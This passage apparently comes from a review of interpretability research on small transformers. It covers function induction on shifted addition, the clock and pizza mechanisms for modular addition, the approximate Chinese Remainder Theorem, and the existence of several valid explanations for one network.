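Ye and colleagues then tried to reproduce function induction in transformers with three layers and four heads per layer. They trained them from scratch on addition with numbers from 0 to 99, with five examples in each prompt. Some networks saw only ordinary addition, and others saw an equal mixture of ordinary and shifted addition. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over five training runs:

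| Trained on | Ordinary sum | Sum plus 1 | Sum plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary sums and sums plus 1 | 53.7% | 42.3% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary sums and sums plus 2 | 16.0% | 75.7% | 10.6% |

The networks trained on ordinary sums and sums plus 1 nearly always gave one of the two answers they had learned, but couldn't use the examples to tell which one was right for the prompt. Adding layers and changing the proportions of the mixture didn't help.

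In the last row, the networks did best on a task they had never seen, because they usually gave the number halfway between the two answers they were trained on. The three percentages also add up to about 100, as they would if the networks gave mostly the same mixture of answers regardless of the examples in the prompt.

A network that scores answers with waves, as the modular addition network does, might behave this way. Suppose it gives a candidate $c$ a score of $\cos w(c-s)$ for the ordinary sum $s$ and adds an equal wave centred on $s+2$. The total is

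$$\cos w(c-s) + \cos w(c-s-2) = 2\cos w \,\cos w(c-s-1).$$

For a slow wave, $\cos w$ is positive and the total peaks at $s+1$, which is never the correct answer in training. If the waves are centred on $s$ and $s+1$, the peak falls halfway between them and the two answers tie, which would explain the near-even split in the second row. Ye and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals, so this explanation is a guess. Fast waves could also separate the answers, and it isn't clear why training didn't produce them.

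The researchers call the study preliminary and think that success may require different training data or a particular order of tasks. The large models had learned ordinary addition and how to follow patterns in text long before they saw this puzzle, while the small networks had to learn everything together from only two kinds of sum.

Small networks can also learn tasks from examples in the prompt. Ye and colleagues describe work by Minegishi and colleagues (2025), who trained two-layer transformers on classification tasks that require this. The networks developed a two-head circuit whose attention patterns match those of the previous token heads and function induction heads in Gemma. They also used several parallel pathways for one task and sometimes adopted shortcuts, both of which complicate the picture in language models too.

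Networks can also develop separate mechanisms for two rules when a cue determines which one applies. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' control experiment, six small transformers relied on different groups of components for the two rules. The three-layer addition networks may differ because they have to infer the rule from five solved sums, whereas the cue identifies it directly.

### Clocks and pizzas

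Toy networks vary more than the addition network described at the start suggests. That network uses attention to multiply cosines and sines and get the summed angle, a method now called the *clock*. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that other training settings lead to a different method, the *pizza*. McCracken and colleagues trained both kinds of network on modular addition. Their clock networks learn how much attention to give each number, while their pizza networks always give both numbers equal attention.

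With equal attention, a head can only average the two points on the circle. If $a$ and $b$ sit at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average is

$$\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right).$$

This average vector lies on the line at half the summed angle, so the rest of the network has to double the angle. In the clock-face example, 4 and 11 sit at 120 and 330 degrees. Their average is (0.18, 0.18), which points at 45 degrees, and doubling gives 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. But the average has a length of only 0.26, and for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, it is zero. With an odd modulus such as 113 it is never zero, but some pairs give a very weak signal. Those pairs differ from one frequency to another, so a network that uses several frequencies can get a stronger signal from one where another is weak.

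Zhong and colleagues also found networks that use both the clock and pizza mechanisms at once, even on this task with fixed data.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs all carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

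The networks do something similar with less tidy sets. If a neuron follows a wave centred on the right answer, it supports every candidate where the wave is positive. For a right answer of 3 modulo 12, three frequencies give these sets:

| Frequency | Candidates supported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 |
| 3 | 3, 7, 11 |

Only 3 is in all three sets. The set for frequency 3 consists of the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as in the exact theorem. The other two are what McCracken and colleagues call *approximate cosets*, which contain numbers close together on the circle for each set's frequency.

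They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. For modulus $n$, $m$ randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer from every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

With $n = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times larger needs only six. In trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

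Whether the three kinds of network use the same algorithm depends on the level of description. The sets of candidates that neurons support have the same structure in all three. But the signal that attention passes to the neurons differs, and an experimenter editing that signal would need to know whether the network was a clock or a pizza network. The two accounts of addition in Llama, as rules or as periodic signals, can be reconciled in much the same way.

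The networks also differ in how much they depend on each part. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses all 56 frequencies available for modulus 113, whereas adding a learned embedding or more layers cuts the number sharply. If all 56 count equally, the right answer scores 56.5 above every wrong one, and deleting one frequency reduces that lead by at most 2, so the damage would be tiny even without any other part of the network compensating. The addition network's need for all its frequencies therefore comes from its architecture, not from modular addition itself.

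### Several correct explanations of one network

Researchers can also disagree about a single trained network. A two-neuron network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, is on:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x+y), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x+y-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

One explanation is that the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if the count reaches 2, which is addition modulo 2. Another is that $h_1 - h_2$ detects whether at least one input is on, $h_2$ detects whether both are, and the network subtracts the second value from the first. Both explanations match every internal value on all four possible inputs.

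Méloux and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, enumerated all the possible explanations of toy networks. They found that several different circuits, and several interpretations of them, met the field's usual standards at the same time. This kind of ambiguity can therefore occur without natural text or a large model.

Repeated searches for the circuit behind the same task seem to agree less in larger models. When Bayat Makou and colleagues searched Pythia-70M three times for the circuit behind one copying task, 68% to 73% of the edges appeared in all three searches. In Pythia-1.4B only 21% to 27% did, yet circuits from different searches performed almost equally well on each other's test data. The researchers warn that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in layout and in basic accuracy on the task.

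### Results by ingredient

| Effect | Suspected ingredient | Small-network result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant components | Dropout | Up to half as many effective features on parity tasks | Weak, because no ablation tested for redundancy |
| Self-repair | Later layers that can respond, or a final normalization | A 10-layer network tolerated the loss of heads | Weak, because only accuracy was measured |
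| More features than dimensions | Features that are usually absent | Appears when features are rare and disappears when they are common | Strong in toy models |
| Distorted dictionary entries | A dictionary with too few entries, and correlated features | Appears with one entry and disappears with two, except when one feature depends on the other | Strong, but concerns the SAE and not the network |
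| Heads that suppress copying | Text in which copying is sometimes wrong | No controlled result in the studies above | Untested there |
| Entropy neurons | Varying uncertainty and a final normalization | No controlled result in the studies above | Untested there |
| Function induction | Several related tasks | Three-layer networks failed to infer which task a prompt called for | Preliminary |
| Different mechanisms for different prompts | A cue that selects one of two rules | Six small transformers used separate components | Strong for very different rules |
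| Several algorithms for one task | Training settings and the form of attention | Clocks, pizzas and mixtures of the two | Strong, though researchers dispute whether the algorithms differ |
| Several valid explanations | None needed | Toy networks allow many | Strong in toy networks |
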